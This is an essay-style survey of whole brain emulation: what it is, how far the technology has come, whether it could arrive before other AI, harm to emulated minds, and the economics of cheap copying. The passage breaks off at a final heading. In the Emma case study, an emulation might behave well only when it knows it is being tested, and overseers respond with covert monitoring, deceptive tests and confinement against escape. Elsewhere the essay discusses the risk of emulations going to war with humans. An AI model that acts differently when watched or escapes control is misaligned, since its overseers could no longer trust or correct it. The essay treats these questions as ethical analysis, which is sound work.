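# Risks from whole brain emulation as a route to digital minds

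## What whole brain emulation is and whether it could arrive before other advanced AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for making a working copy of a particular brain in software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan and run the model on a computer, where it would behave as that brain would have behaved. Each running copy is called an emulation, and the whole process is informally called "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated any animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

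In much of the writing on risk, the conclusions depend on which technology arrives first. In an emulation-first transition, human emulations come before other human-level AI, so the first software able to do a person's work would be copies of people, with their memories and motives. If other AI comes first, it would already have changed the world by the time emulations arrive, and emulations may matter much less.

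### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. An emulation reproduces both a system's outward behaviour and the internal chain of causes behind it, down to some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation reproduces only the behaviour.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal definition. A system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one mapping between the two systems' states. A model of a brain would probably fail this strict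 test because brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow until the model and the brain behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the brain might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

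The same test applies to current projects. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model might predict a lot about brains, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation unless it also reproduces the causes of what it predicts. Two related technologies also come up often in the risk literature. A partial emulation reproduces some of what makes a brain intelligent but not a whole person, and neuromorphic AI uses principles copied from the brain without copying any individual's brain.

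### From a brain to a running model

Technicians scan a dead brain by fixing it chemically to preserve its structure, cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick and imaging every section, usually with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron from section to section and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People check the tracing because the software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two together. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

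Simulating a brain requires more information than a connectome contains. Electron microscopy captures shape and very little chemistry, so the map omits much of how one neuron affects the next. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue with a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and lets researchers label the proteins there. Modellers still need equations for how each neuron fires, recordings from living brains to set the numbers in those equations, and rules for plasticity, the changes in and between neurons by which a brain learns and remembers.

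The last step is to give the model a simulated or robotic body and surroundings. The body's senses feed signals into the model, the model's output moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up. Modellers can then compare the behaviour with the original animal's and go back to find what they missed.

Sandberg and Bostrom's main hypothesis is that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, using only a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. This made it credible in 2008 that emulation could arrive before other advanced AI. AI researchers then had no clear way to measure how far they were from success, while emulation looked like a very large engineering job with a well-defined end.

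### The 2008 roadmap

The size of that job depends on how detailed the copy has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have what physicists call scale separation, meaning that events below some level of detail don't affect the larger behaviour, much as a program's logic does not depend on the exact currents in a chip. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible. The roadmap lists eleven candidate levels, from abstract modules in the style of classic AI (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). In an informal poll, most of the experts they consulted expected the right level to be between 4 and 6.

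| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year on a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |

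The years are estimates of when there will be enough processing power to run a human-scale model in real time. The early date is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the late one on the trend for ordinary computers. With a budget of $1 billion, the early date would come 11 years sooner and the late one 19 years sooner. A model that followed single molecules would need about 10^43 operations per second, so it would not be possible until the next century at the earliest. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of this century. Their forecast covers only computers, not the scanning or the neuroscience, and assumes that computer prices keep falling at the past rate.

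The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 that deliberately avoided economic and social consequences, ethics and personal identity, because the organisers thought those discussions would go better with a firmer understanding of the brain. The literature on risk therefore came later, from Bostrom and Sandberg themselves, Carl Shulman, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had attended the workshop.

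### Where the technology stands

There is still no good model of a worm's brain, which Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report, attributes to missing data. Computing power has not been the main obstacle for small brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons notes that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, enough for several worms.

Data on brain structure have improved fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Complete connectomes now exist for about ten worms and for adult fruit flies. Mammals are far behind. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre. The largest such piece of human brain is about the same size, less than a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders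 have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes.

Recordings of brain activity lag behind maps of brain structure. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and in the worm the best attempts reach about half. Physical limits will probably prevent full recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone modelling a human brain would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which is an unsolved problem. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

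Scale alone does not solve this. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. According to Schons, the model simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells, and used a fraction of the real number of synapses. Under the 2008 definition, the model is a loose simulation rather than an emulation.

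Schons nonetheless thinks many people now alive will see a human-scale emulation. He expects an accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, in three to eight years. If that works, he estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could be ten times higher and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, so he is already assuming large savings. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. A copy of a particular person, which is what emulation means by definition and what most of the risk literature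 is about, would come later.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

A video released by a startup in March 2026 gave several million people a different impression. It showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, next to a flickering image of its brain. The startup's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The team joined existing models. The brain came from a published model of about 140,000 very simple neurons, wired according to the map of a female fly's brain that the FlyWire project completed in 2024. The body came from NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world stimulated some of the model's sensory neurons, activity spread through the wiring, and software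 read a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The software turned their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". Separate controllers, which the body's developers had already trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. The team set by hand how strongly a given neuron affected speed or turning. Learning and plasticity were largely absent, and the team called the visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it barely influenced what the fly did.

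Neuroscientists objected to the word "upload" more than to the engineering. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into coordinated steps, and the demonstration included none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, makes the most damaging point, that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have driven the same body and produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) calls this a "puppet effect" and adds that even random signals could produce movement that looks like fly behaviour. The foundation, which works on standards for brain emulation, wants validation to compare the model's internal activity with that of living flies.

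Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees, but the critics are right here. On his view, every earlier model that included real wiring was already a partial upload, so the word no longer distinguishes anything. The video cannot show that the brain model is doing something meaningful, though it may be, and an earlier version did predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

One of the gaps has since narrowed. In September, MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a map that covers the nerve cord as well as the brain. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues had already included this map in their 2025 count, crediting it to Berg and colleagues. Modellers can now include the wiring that controls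 the fly's walking, but they still lack the neurons' firing properties and rules for learning.

### Timing against other AI

djbinder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, compares progress in whole brain emulation with the pace of AI in detail. Its figures are rough. djbinder wrote it with the help of an AI model, which drafted most of the appendices.

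Scanning a human brain looks expensive but feasible. It would take about 190,000 microscope-years with present electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy with faster optics might cut that to 16,000, so 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year, and their parts would cost $1 billion to $2 billion in total. djbinder doubts that even a superintelligent AI would find a fundamentally better method, though he says he hasn't looked very hard.

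Plasticity worries djbinder more. Neuroscientists have good equations for what a neuron does over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, partly because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys it, so nobody can look at the same one twice. Most existing models omit long-term change. A human emulation built that way could not form new memories, and djbinder thinks it would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Slightly wrong rules might be worse than missing ones in one respect, because the result could pass for the original person for a while. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all shift mood or memory through the same molecular machinery, and he suspects that a flawed upload would be someone "effectively drunk or insane". Nobody knows whether finding the right rules would take a million laboratory measurements, costing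 around $100 million, or a hundred million, costing $5 billion to $10 billion.

The running costs depend on more assumptions. The more detailed of the 2025 report's two human-scale models needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, between levels 4 and 5 of the old roadmap, and nearly all of those operations simulate synapses. Most synapses are idle at any instant, so updating them only when a signal arrives would cut the total by a factor of 10 to 50. Memory then becomes the limit. Storing the state of every synapse takes several million gigabytes, and an H100, a standard AI chip, holds 80. djbinder's central estimate is 20,000 such chips per emulation, which at $2 per chip-hour is $40,000 an hour. This assumes that deleting many of the weakest synapses does no harm, which nobody has tested in models of this kind. Without the deletions, an emulation would need about 40,000 chips, at $80,000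 an hour.

An emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, which could run some 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. Chips will get cheaper, and a neural network trained to imitate an emulation might need far fewer of them, but djbinder could not work out how much this would save or how much of the person the network would preserve.

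He also asks how long emulation would take if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and took over the research. Some steps would still run at the speed of chemistry and cell growth. Learning the rules of plasticity would take 3 to 12 months, since cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months and would raise the question of whether an emulated mouse can suffer. The human scan would take 2 to 4 months more. Because these steps mostly have to happen in sequence, he considers a total of six months very optimistic and a year or more realistic.

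AI systems at the end of 2026 already carry out long software and research tasks with little supervision, and they are improving quickly. djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. By contrast, researchers have not finished emulating a worm or mapped a mouse connectome, and an optimistic date for human emulation is the late 2040s. Emulation therefore looks very unlikely to arrive before other advanced AI.

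Whole brain emulation could conceivably arrive first if AI progress stalled for decades just short of human level, or if governments halted it and kept paying for neuroscience. But a halt that came before AI could do the neuroscience would have to last until human researchers finished it themselves, which would take more than twenty years on Schons's figures. Heavy use of weaker AI in the laboratory might shorten the wait, though Schons doubts that it would speed up all of the dozens of dependent steps. Emulations are more likely to come one or several years after human-level AI, with that AI doing most of the work.

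Whenever emulations arrive, the hazards are mistreatment of them, the effects of cheap copying on wages and political power, a careless race to build them, and a failure to control them once they exist.

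## Harm to the emulated minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His main example, which did not involve emulations, was a very capable AI that simulates people inside itself to study human psychology. If the simulations were detailed enough, the simulated people would have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake, and the AI might destroy them as soon as it had its answer. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, lists two further motives for simulating people. The AI could threaten to hurt them as blackmail, or it could create so many that people outside began to wonder whether they were simulations too.

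Bostrom classed mind crime with the "malignant" failures, such as an AI that wipes out humanity. One member of the reading group objected that actual humans could carry on after a mind crime, and that it could easily happen more than once. The objection seems right, and it makes mind crime more relevant to emulation, because a company in full control of its computers could commit it in the ordinary course of business, without any wider disaster.

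Bostrom's AI might also create such minds without its designers' knowledge, whereas people who build emulations would create them on purpose. They aim to reproduce the causes of a brain's behaviour, and if those causes also produce experience, the copy will have experiences. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, describes a later use of the term "mind crime" that explicitly includes "digitally mapped human brains".

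### Where harm could occur

Sandberg expects researchers to emulate animals first, starting with pond snails and fruit flies and then moving on to mice, according to Inverse. An emulated mouse would appeal to laboratories because it could replace living mice and because researchers could repeat an experiment on the same mouse thousands of times.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for emulated animals. Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and "treat it correspondingly" (quoted in BioEdge). An ethics committee would then review a virtual experiment as it reviews a live one. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that a procedure too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for its emulation. The laboratory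 would also have to justify the number of runs, provide tolerable surroundings and relieve pain. Pain relief might be easier than in a living animal because software can block a signal without side effects.

The analogy gives little guidance on deletion, because an emulated mouse, unlike a dead one, can be restarted from a saved copy. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, lists when to "kill" or "revive" an emulation among the open questions. It is also unclear how accurate a model must be before the principle applies. The case for applying it to a loose model such as Eon's virtual fly is much weaker than it would be for a faithful copy.

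Early human emulations would probably contain errors, and slightly wrong rules for plasticity could leave someone confused or psychotic. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe cognitive impairments. The machines would experience their own deficits and have no one to represent them on an ethics committee. To find the faults, developers would run the emulation, stop it, change something and restart it from a saved state. Each restart would discard the emulation's experiences from the last run, which looks like a memory lapse if the run lasted a minute but much more like a death if it lasted a year.

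Once copies of healthy people exist, they could also be stolen. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft", in which someone steals a copy to torture it, enslave it or extract its secrets. The original might never find out. Hanson thinks there are many defences, but a thief who succeeds once can make as many more copies as their computers can run.

Running an emulation faster makes neglect worse. In Hanson's scenario, a typical working emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience an eight-hour night as about 11 months and a two-day weekend as about five and a half years. A technician who left an emulation alone in an empty virtual room over a weekend would put it in solitary confinement for longer than many prison sentences. Early emulations would be far slower. At five times human speed, the maximum in djbinder's estimate, the weekend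 would feel like ten days. Software that pauses an emulation whenever its supervisor is away would remove most of this risk with little effort.

### Whether an emulation would feel anything

Emulations can be harmed only if they have experiences, and their behaviour cannot show whether they do. An accurate copy will complain of pain whenever the original would have, whether or not it feels any. People who argue that it does feel pain usually imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to say which replacement would end the person's experiences.

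Some theories imply that the experience would still end. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, not on the program it runs. On this theory, an ordinary processor has the wrong physical structure, so even a perfect emulation running on one would feel little or nothing. The same brain model built as a physical network of artificial neurons might be conscious. Biological views exclude every computer because they tie consciousness to living tissue or its particular chemistry.

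Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think the case for both positions is weak, but they argue from uncertainty rather than claiming to refute them. They think it would be reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to give it less than a 1 per cent chance of having interests comparable to a human's. It would be wrong to do something painful to a coma patient who is probably conscious, even if the patient turned out not to be. Nobody would let an airline impose a 1 per cent risk of serious harm on its passengers.

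The 1 per cent floor is a judgement, and a convinced defender of integrated information theory would set it lower. But the amount of experience at stake could be enormous. Bradley and Saad's example includes about 10 billion years of it, so a 1 per cent probability gives an expected 100 million years, and a probability of one in ten thousand still gives a million. Their argument is weaker for a single short run, where a sceptic could reasonably decide that the knowledge gained is worth a very small risk.

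Uncertainty is also a reason against uploading oneself. The scan destroys the brain, so if the sceptical theories are right, the person dies and leaves behind a program that reports having survived. Friends would believe it, and each apparent success would encourage more people to upload. If everyone did, civilisation would continue with nobody experiencing it.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious. Caplan (2016) calls a world of enslaved emulations and rich humans "a great outcome", but the prospect of emulations replacing humans horrifies him. In a discussion on Econlib (2016), his colleague Hanson answered that this horror makes sense only to people who share Caplan's conviction about consciousness. That is true, but no experiment has shown the conviction to be wrong. The cautious course is to treat emulations as if they were conscious, but not to destroy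 a healthy brain on the assumption that they are.

### The case of Emma

Treating emulations well may conflict with making them safe. Bradley and Saad develop this argument through a story set in 2080, long after AI disasters have led governments to ban the most advanced conventional AI. A company called OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, who begins as a rough average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers. Her mind goes through the equivalent of several million years of incoherent processing, then states like dreaming or psychosis, before she can think clearly. OpenMind then tries to align her, which means giving her goals that fit human values and checking that they last. This takes about 10 million years of experience, in just under two calendar years, before customers may use her. Tests on groups of copies add 10 billion years of experience.

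| What OpenMind does | Reason | Wrong to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her believe she has escaped or is already at work in the world | She might behave well only while she knows it is a test | Deception |
| Monitors her thoughts without telling her | Hidden plans would not show in her behaviour | Surveillance |
| Erases memories and rewrites beliefs and goals | To remove hostile aims | Brainwashing |
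| Puts her through betrayal, bereavement and exclusion | Her goals must hold up under stress | Infliction of suffering |
| Keeps her in a secure laboratory and virtual worlds | She might escape or copy herself | Confinement |
| Limits her ability to seek power or improve herself | Her goals might still be wrong | Stunting |
| Deletes unsatisfactory copies | They are of no further use or might be dangerous | Destruction |

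Bradley and Saad's list of ten wrongs also includes creating Emma for such a purpose, making her work without fair pay and denying her any political say. These wrongs stem more from OpenMind's business than from safety concerns, since paying Emma would not make her more dangerous.

The conflict is hardest to avoid when a test requires deception. A test of what Emma would do when free works only if she thinks she is free, but she cannot give informed consent to tests she doesn't know about. It is also impossible to ask her permission for the process that first makes her able to give or refuse it. OpenMind could shape her to approve of all this afterwards, but her approval would then result from the same treatment it is supposed to excuse.

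OpenMind might try to compensate Emma with enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad reply that past favours to a colleague do not entitle anyone to punch her, and that pleasure for a later Emma does not benefit the earlier Emmas that OpenMind deleted. OpenMind might also argue that if it slows down, a crueller company will win. But every company can argue this, and by acting on it they create the race they fear.

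Emma is not a copy of a specific person, and this matters more than Bradley and Saad acknowledge. She resembles the generic emulations that Schons expects to come first, and the argument looks strong for those. A copy of one volunteer would start with an adult's values and need much less shaping. The volunteer could also agree before the scan to tests that the copy would not recognise, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo. Hanson expects emulations to accept such tests, and to behave more loyally because any odd situation might be one. Prior consent would make some deception acceptable, but one person could hardly consent to millions of years of it on behalf of thousands of copies.

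Bradley and Saad do not think ethical alignment is impossible. They suggest a worldwide moratorium on emulations and deep learning systems beyond the current frontier until there is an adequate plan for both safety and good treatment. They concede this may be unrealistic, so they also propose bans on particular designs, more research on AI consciousness and safety, legal protection, and a tax. The tax would rise with the signs that a system has moral status and with how badly its owner would be treating it if it did.

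### Hanson's happier emulations

Hanson expects most emulated lives to be worth living. In his scenario, emulations work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, and earn little more than the cost of their hardware. But they need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, they spend their leisure in comfortable virtual worlds, and they can retire cheaply by running slowly. Most would be copies of exceptionally productive people, who tend to be happier than average. Hanson thinks this world does well when judged by the number of people who are glad to be alive.

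In the emulation economy Robin Hanson describes, most work is done by "spurs", copies that an emulation makes for one short task. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes spurs that last a couple of subjective hours and then end. Hanson thinks emulations would see a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and would not call its end death. In a 2017 talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he compares it to going to a party that you know you will forget.

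The comparison works reasonably well for a copy that lasts an hour, but less well for one that runs for months and makes friends. Hanson also expects emulations to adopt this attitude because it is useful to them, which is no evidence that it is correct. Emulations that dreaded ending would make fewer spurs (short-lived copies) and lose work to those that didn't, so the attitude would spread even if it were wrong.

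Another example from the talk raises a problem for his optimism. An emulation remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years, but every day it made a thousand copies, each of which did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. That is 2,000 hours of work a day, against 22 hours of free time for the surviving copy, so work fills about 99 per cent of the time the copies live through. The survivor remembers a life of leisure, so its opinion of that life would be very weak evidence of what most of those hours were like.

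### Consent and selection for compliance

Caplan's main objection in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* is about who would choose the people to copy. He asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He argues that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and their owners would control the conditions each copy woke up in. An employer could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out how well that mind can work, then threaten the other copies with pain if they did worse. Since the owners would have selected for docility, they would have little reason to fear a revolt. Caplan concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves.

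Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour and are a poor way to get the creativity or initiative that most emulated jobs would need. *The Future of Slavery*, his longer answer, adds that slaves have usually been a minority, about 10 per cent of people in the Roman Empire and the American South. The figure for the South is much too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. Hanson makes a better point about the first emulations in *Caplan Debate Status*. Their scans would be destructive, so either the people scanned expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will.

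Emulations' speed would also make them harder for a slave owner to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checked on fast workers once a day would see them only once every three or four years of their subjective time. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, who were far from typical slaves.

Caplan's worry about selection does not depend on torture, which Hanson is probably right to think would be a bad way to run most firms. Emulation would let an owner duplicate the one worker who never resisted, which no slave owner in history could do. Hanson concedes much of the basis for this worry. He writes that where the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector, and that he can offer little assurance that attitudes to slavery won't change.

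Steve Petersen argues that it is permissible to create artificial people who want above all to serve. Bradley and Saad object that OpenMind would have to instil this desire in Emma, and that anyone made this way should have a chance to reconsider. Copying a volunteer who already likes to serve avoids the first objection but not the second. After ten subjective years of filing tax returns, a copy might want to stop. Its employer could then delete it, often at a profit, and restart the version that had just agreed to the work, so that every worker would have consented without knowing what the job was like.

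*Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating emulated minds, treats their vulnerability as a matter of institutional design more than of individual ethics. That seems right, because a considerate employer can protect only its own copies. The law would have to let every emulation refuse further copying and leave its job without facing deletion. If Hanson is right that running retired emulations at slow speed is very cheap, cost need not be an obstacle.

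## What cheap copying does to wages and political power

An emulation that is free to leave its job must still pay for the computer it runs on, so its freedom depends on what it can earn. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that copying would push wages down until they barely covered that cost. He later based *The Age of Em* on the same conclusion.

### How copying lowers wages

Hanson imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The copy would have her skills but none of her possessions, and would have to support itself. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could instead take out a loan for its own hardware and repay it. The copy then gets the same offer, and so do its copies. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a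 little, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest she will accept.

Even if most emulated lawyers refused to be copied, copying the few who agreed would still drive down wages, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. A large fraction of all contract lawyers might end up as copies of one person.

Hanson gave Gizmodo a later version of the rule, which amounts to

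w = h + T/n + p.

Here w is the hourly wage and h is the hourly cost of renting and running the hardware. T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, spread over its working hours, and n is the number of copies that share that training. The last term, p, is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. With a million copies, the training term is almost zero, so the wage is close to h. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people have become emulations.

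Suppose djbinder's figure of $40,000 an hour for running an emulation halves every two years. At first, nobody would hire an emulation for work that a person will do for $200 an hour. The cost has to fall by a factor of 200 to match that person, which takes between seven and eight halvings, or about 15 years. It reaches $20 after 11 halvings, or 22 years. If emulations ran at five times human speed for the same hourly cost, each date would come almost five years sooner.

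Around year 15, an emulated lawyer costs $200 an hour and her work sells for $300. An investor orders more copies until the price falls to $200, and human lawyers can't charge more than that for the same work. The limit falls to $100 two years later and to about $1.20 after 30 years, which would not feed and house a human in a rich country.

Wages might fall less smoothly than this. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that new copies would also bid up the price of computing, so wages would fall and hardware costs would rise until they met. Until factories caught up with demand, the owners of computers would profit from the higher price.

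Past machines mostly raised wages because they did some jobs and made people more productive at the rest. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models this as a first stage, which ends when machines take over most jobs and wages start to fall along with computer prices. Bostrom compares this change to what happened to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more valuable, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s.

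Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that emulations are such close substitutes for humans that if they are much better at any jobs, they are probably better at most. Humans would probably keep physical work for longer, and Hanson thinks janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, a guide for the same reading group, expects smart machines always to complement somebody, and expects rich people to keep paying others to motivate and befriend them. He may be right about machines that are very unlike people, but an emulated life coach could do those jobs too, unless the client insisted on a biological one.

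### The economy of *The Age of Em*

Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Hanson's figures are best read as estimates of what would happen if emulations were cheap, markets were competitive and governments regulated little.

Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, partly because factories could make workers as fast as they make other capital. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories can reproduce their own mass. He also argues from history. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia and now doubles about every 15, which is 60 times as fast. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of three months, so doubling every few weeks would take a bigger jump. The history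 is thin evidence, since there have been only two such jumps, to farming and to industry. The factory argument is better, but it assumes that supplies of energy and raw materials can grow as fast as the economy.

Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two. An emulation running at the speed he considers typical, 1,000 times human speed, would experience that as one or two thousand years. He does not claim to know what comes next.

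Copies of very few people would make up most of the workforce. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a "clan", and in the book most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In the MIT interview he said that most emulations would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". Both figures imply that nearly everyone alive would have no copies in regular work.

### What humans would live on

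In Hanson's scenario, all humans have to retire soon after emulations arrive, but as a group they are rich and quickly get richer because they own much of the capital in a booming economy. Since 1994 he has advised people to diversify early by buying shares and property, and perhaps by selling a fraction of their future wages.

The average hides the fact that people with nothing invested gain nothing from any rate of return. Bostrom notes that about 30 per cent of people in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth. Redistribution could fix this cheaply. Bostrom thinks that even a single country could give every human a generous income for the share of its budget that many countries now spend on foreign aid. Hanson would rather tax emulations than ban them, though he admits that the tax would take from poor copies to pay relatively rich humans.

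All this depends on emulations respecting the property of people who no longer contribute anything. Caplan doubts they would for long. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that even a small risk of conflict in each generation of emulations becomes a very high risk in each human generation. At 1,000 times human speed, 25 subjective years pass in about nine days. If each such generation carried a 0.1 per cent risk of war with humans, the risk over 25 calendar years would be about 63 per cent. If the era of emulations lasted only one or two years, the risk would be 4 to 8 per cent, which is still alarming. Hanson replies that groups rarely rebel when they live, work and trade with everyone else, so he warns against segregating emulations or treating them as property. Integration would probably lower the risk, but it would be hard to maintain when emulations think 1,000 times faster than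 humans.

### What competition might remove

Hanson believes that most emulations would be glad to be alive. Bostrom starts from much the same economic assumptions in *Multipolar scenarios*, the chapter of *Superintelligence* on worlds with many competing powers, but finds no good reason to expect this.

He thinks legal freedom would make little difference at subsistence wages, because a free worker would spend the whole wage on the same upkeep that a slave's owner would pay for. If the law required higher pay, investors could copy workers who liked to give the surplus back. The right to quit would still be worth something to workers with savings, but workers without savings could use it only to have their emulation stopped.

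No one could infer an emulation's mood from its surroundings, because software could adjust the mood directly. Owners would choose whichever mood was most productive. That might be joyful eagerness, in which case Bostrom thinks the emulation economy could be close to paradise, but it might also be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

Over time, competition could remove much of what people value in life. Young animals play partly to learn skills, but emulations would start work as trained adults and wouldn't need play for that. Art and humour may have evolved partly to advertise health or intelligence, which an auditor could check in an emulation by inspecting its records or code. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) also describes emulations that hire specialised software modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally to make decisions about their own lives.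 Emulations that kept doing these things themselves would be less efficient and would be outcompeted. Bostrom calls the extreme case "a Disneyland without children", in which the economy is still growing but nobody is left who can experience anything.

Scott Alexander, in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), is "pretty sure" that competition necessarily pares minds down like this once they can be edited. Bostrom claims only that it could happen, which is as much as the evidence supports. A module for mathematics might work only with the language module it developed alongside, and then human-like minds would stay competitive. Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore partly about timing, since he describes the year or two before anyone can rebuild a mind and Bostrom's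 worst cases come afterwards.

Bostrom's remedy is to tax the efficient but empty arrangements and subsidise minds that still enjoy things. A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose out to them, so he concludes that only a singleton could make the policy last. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

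### If other AI is cheaper

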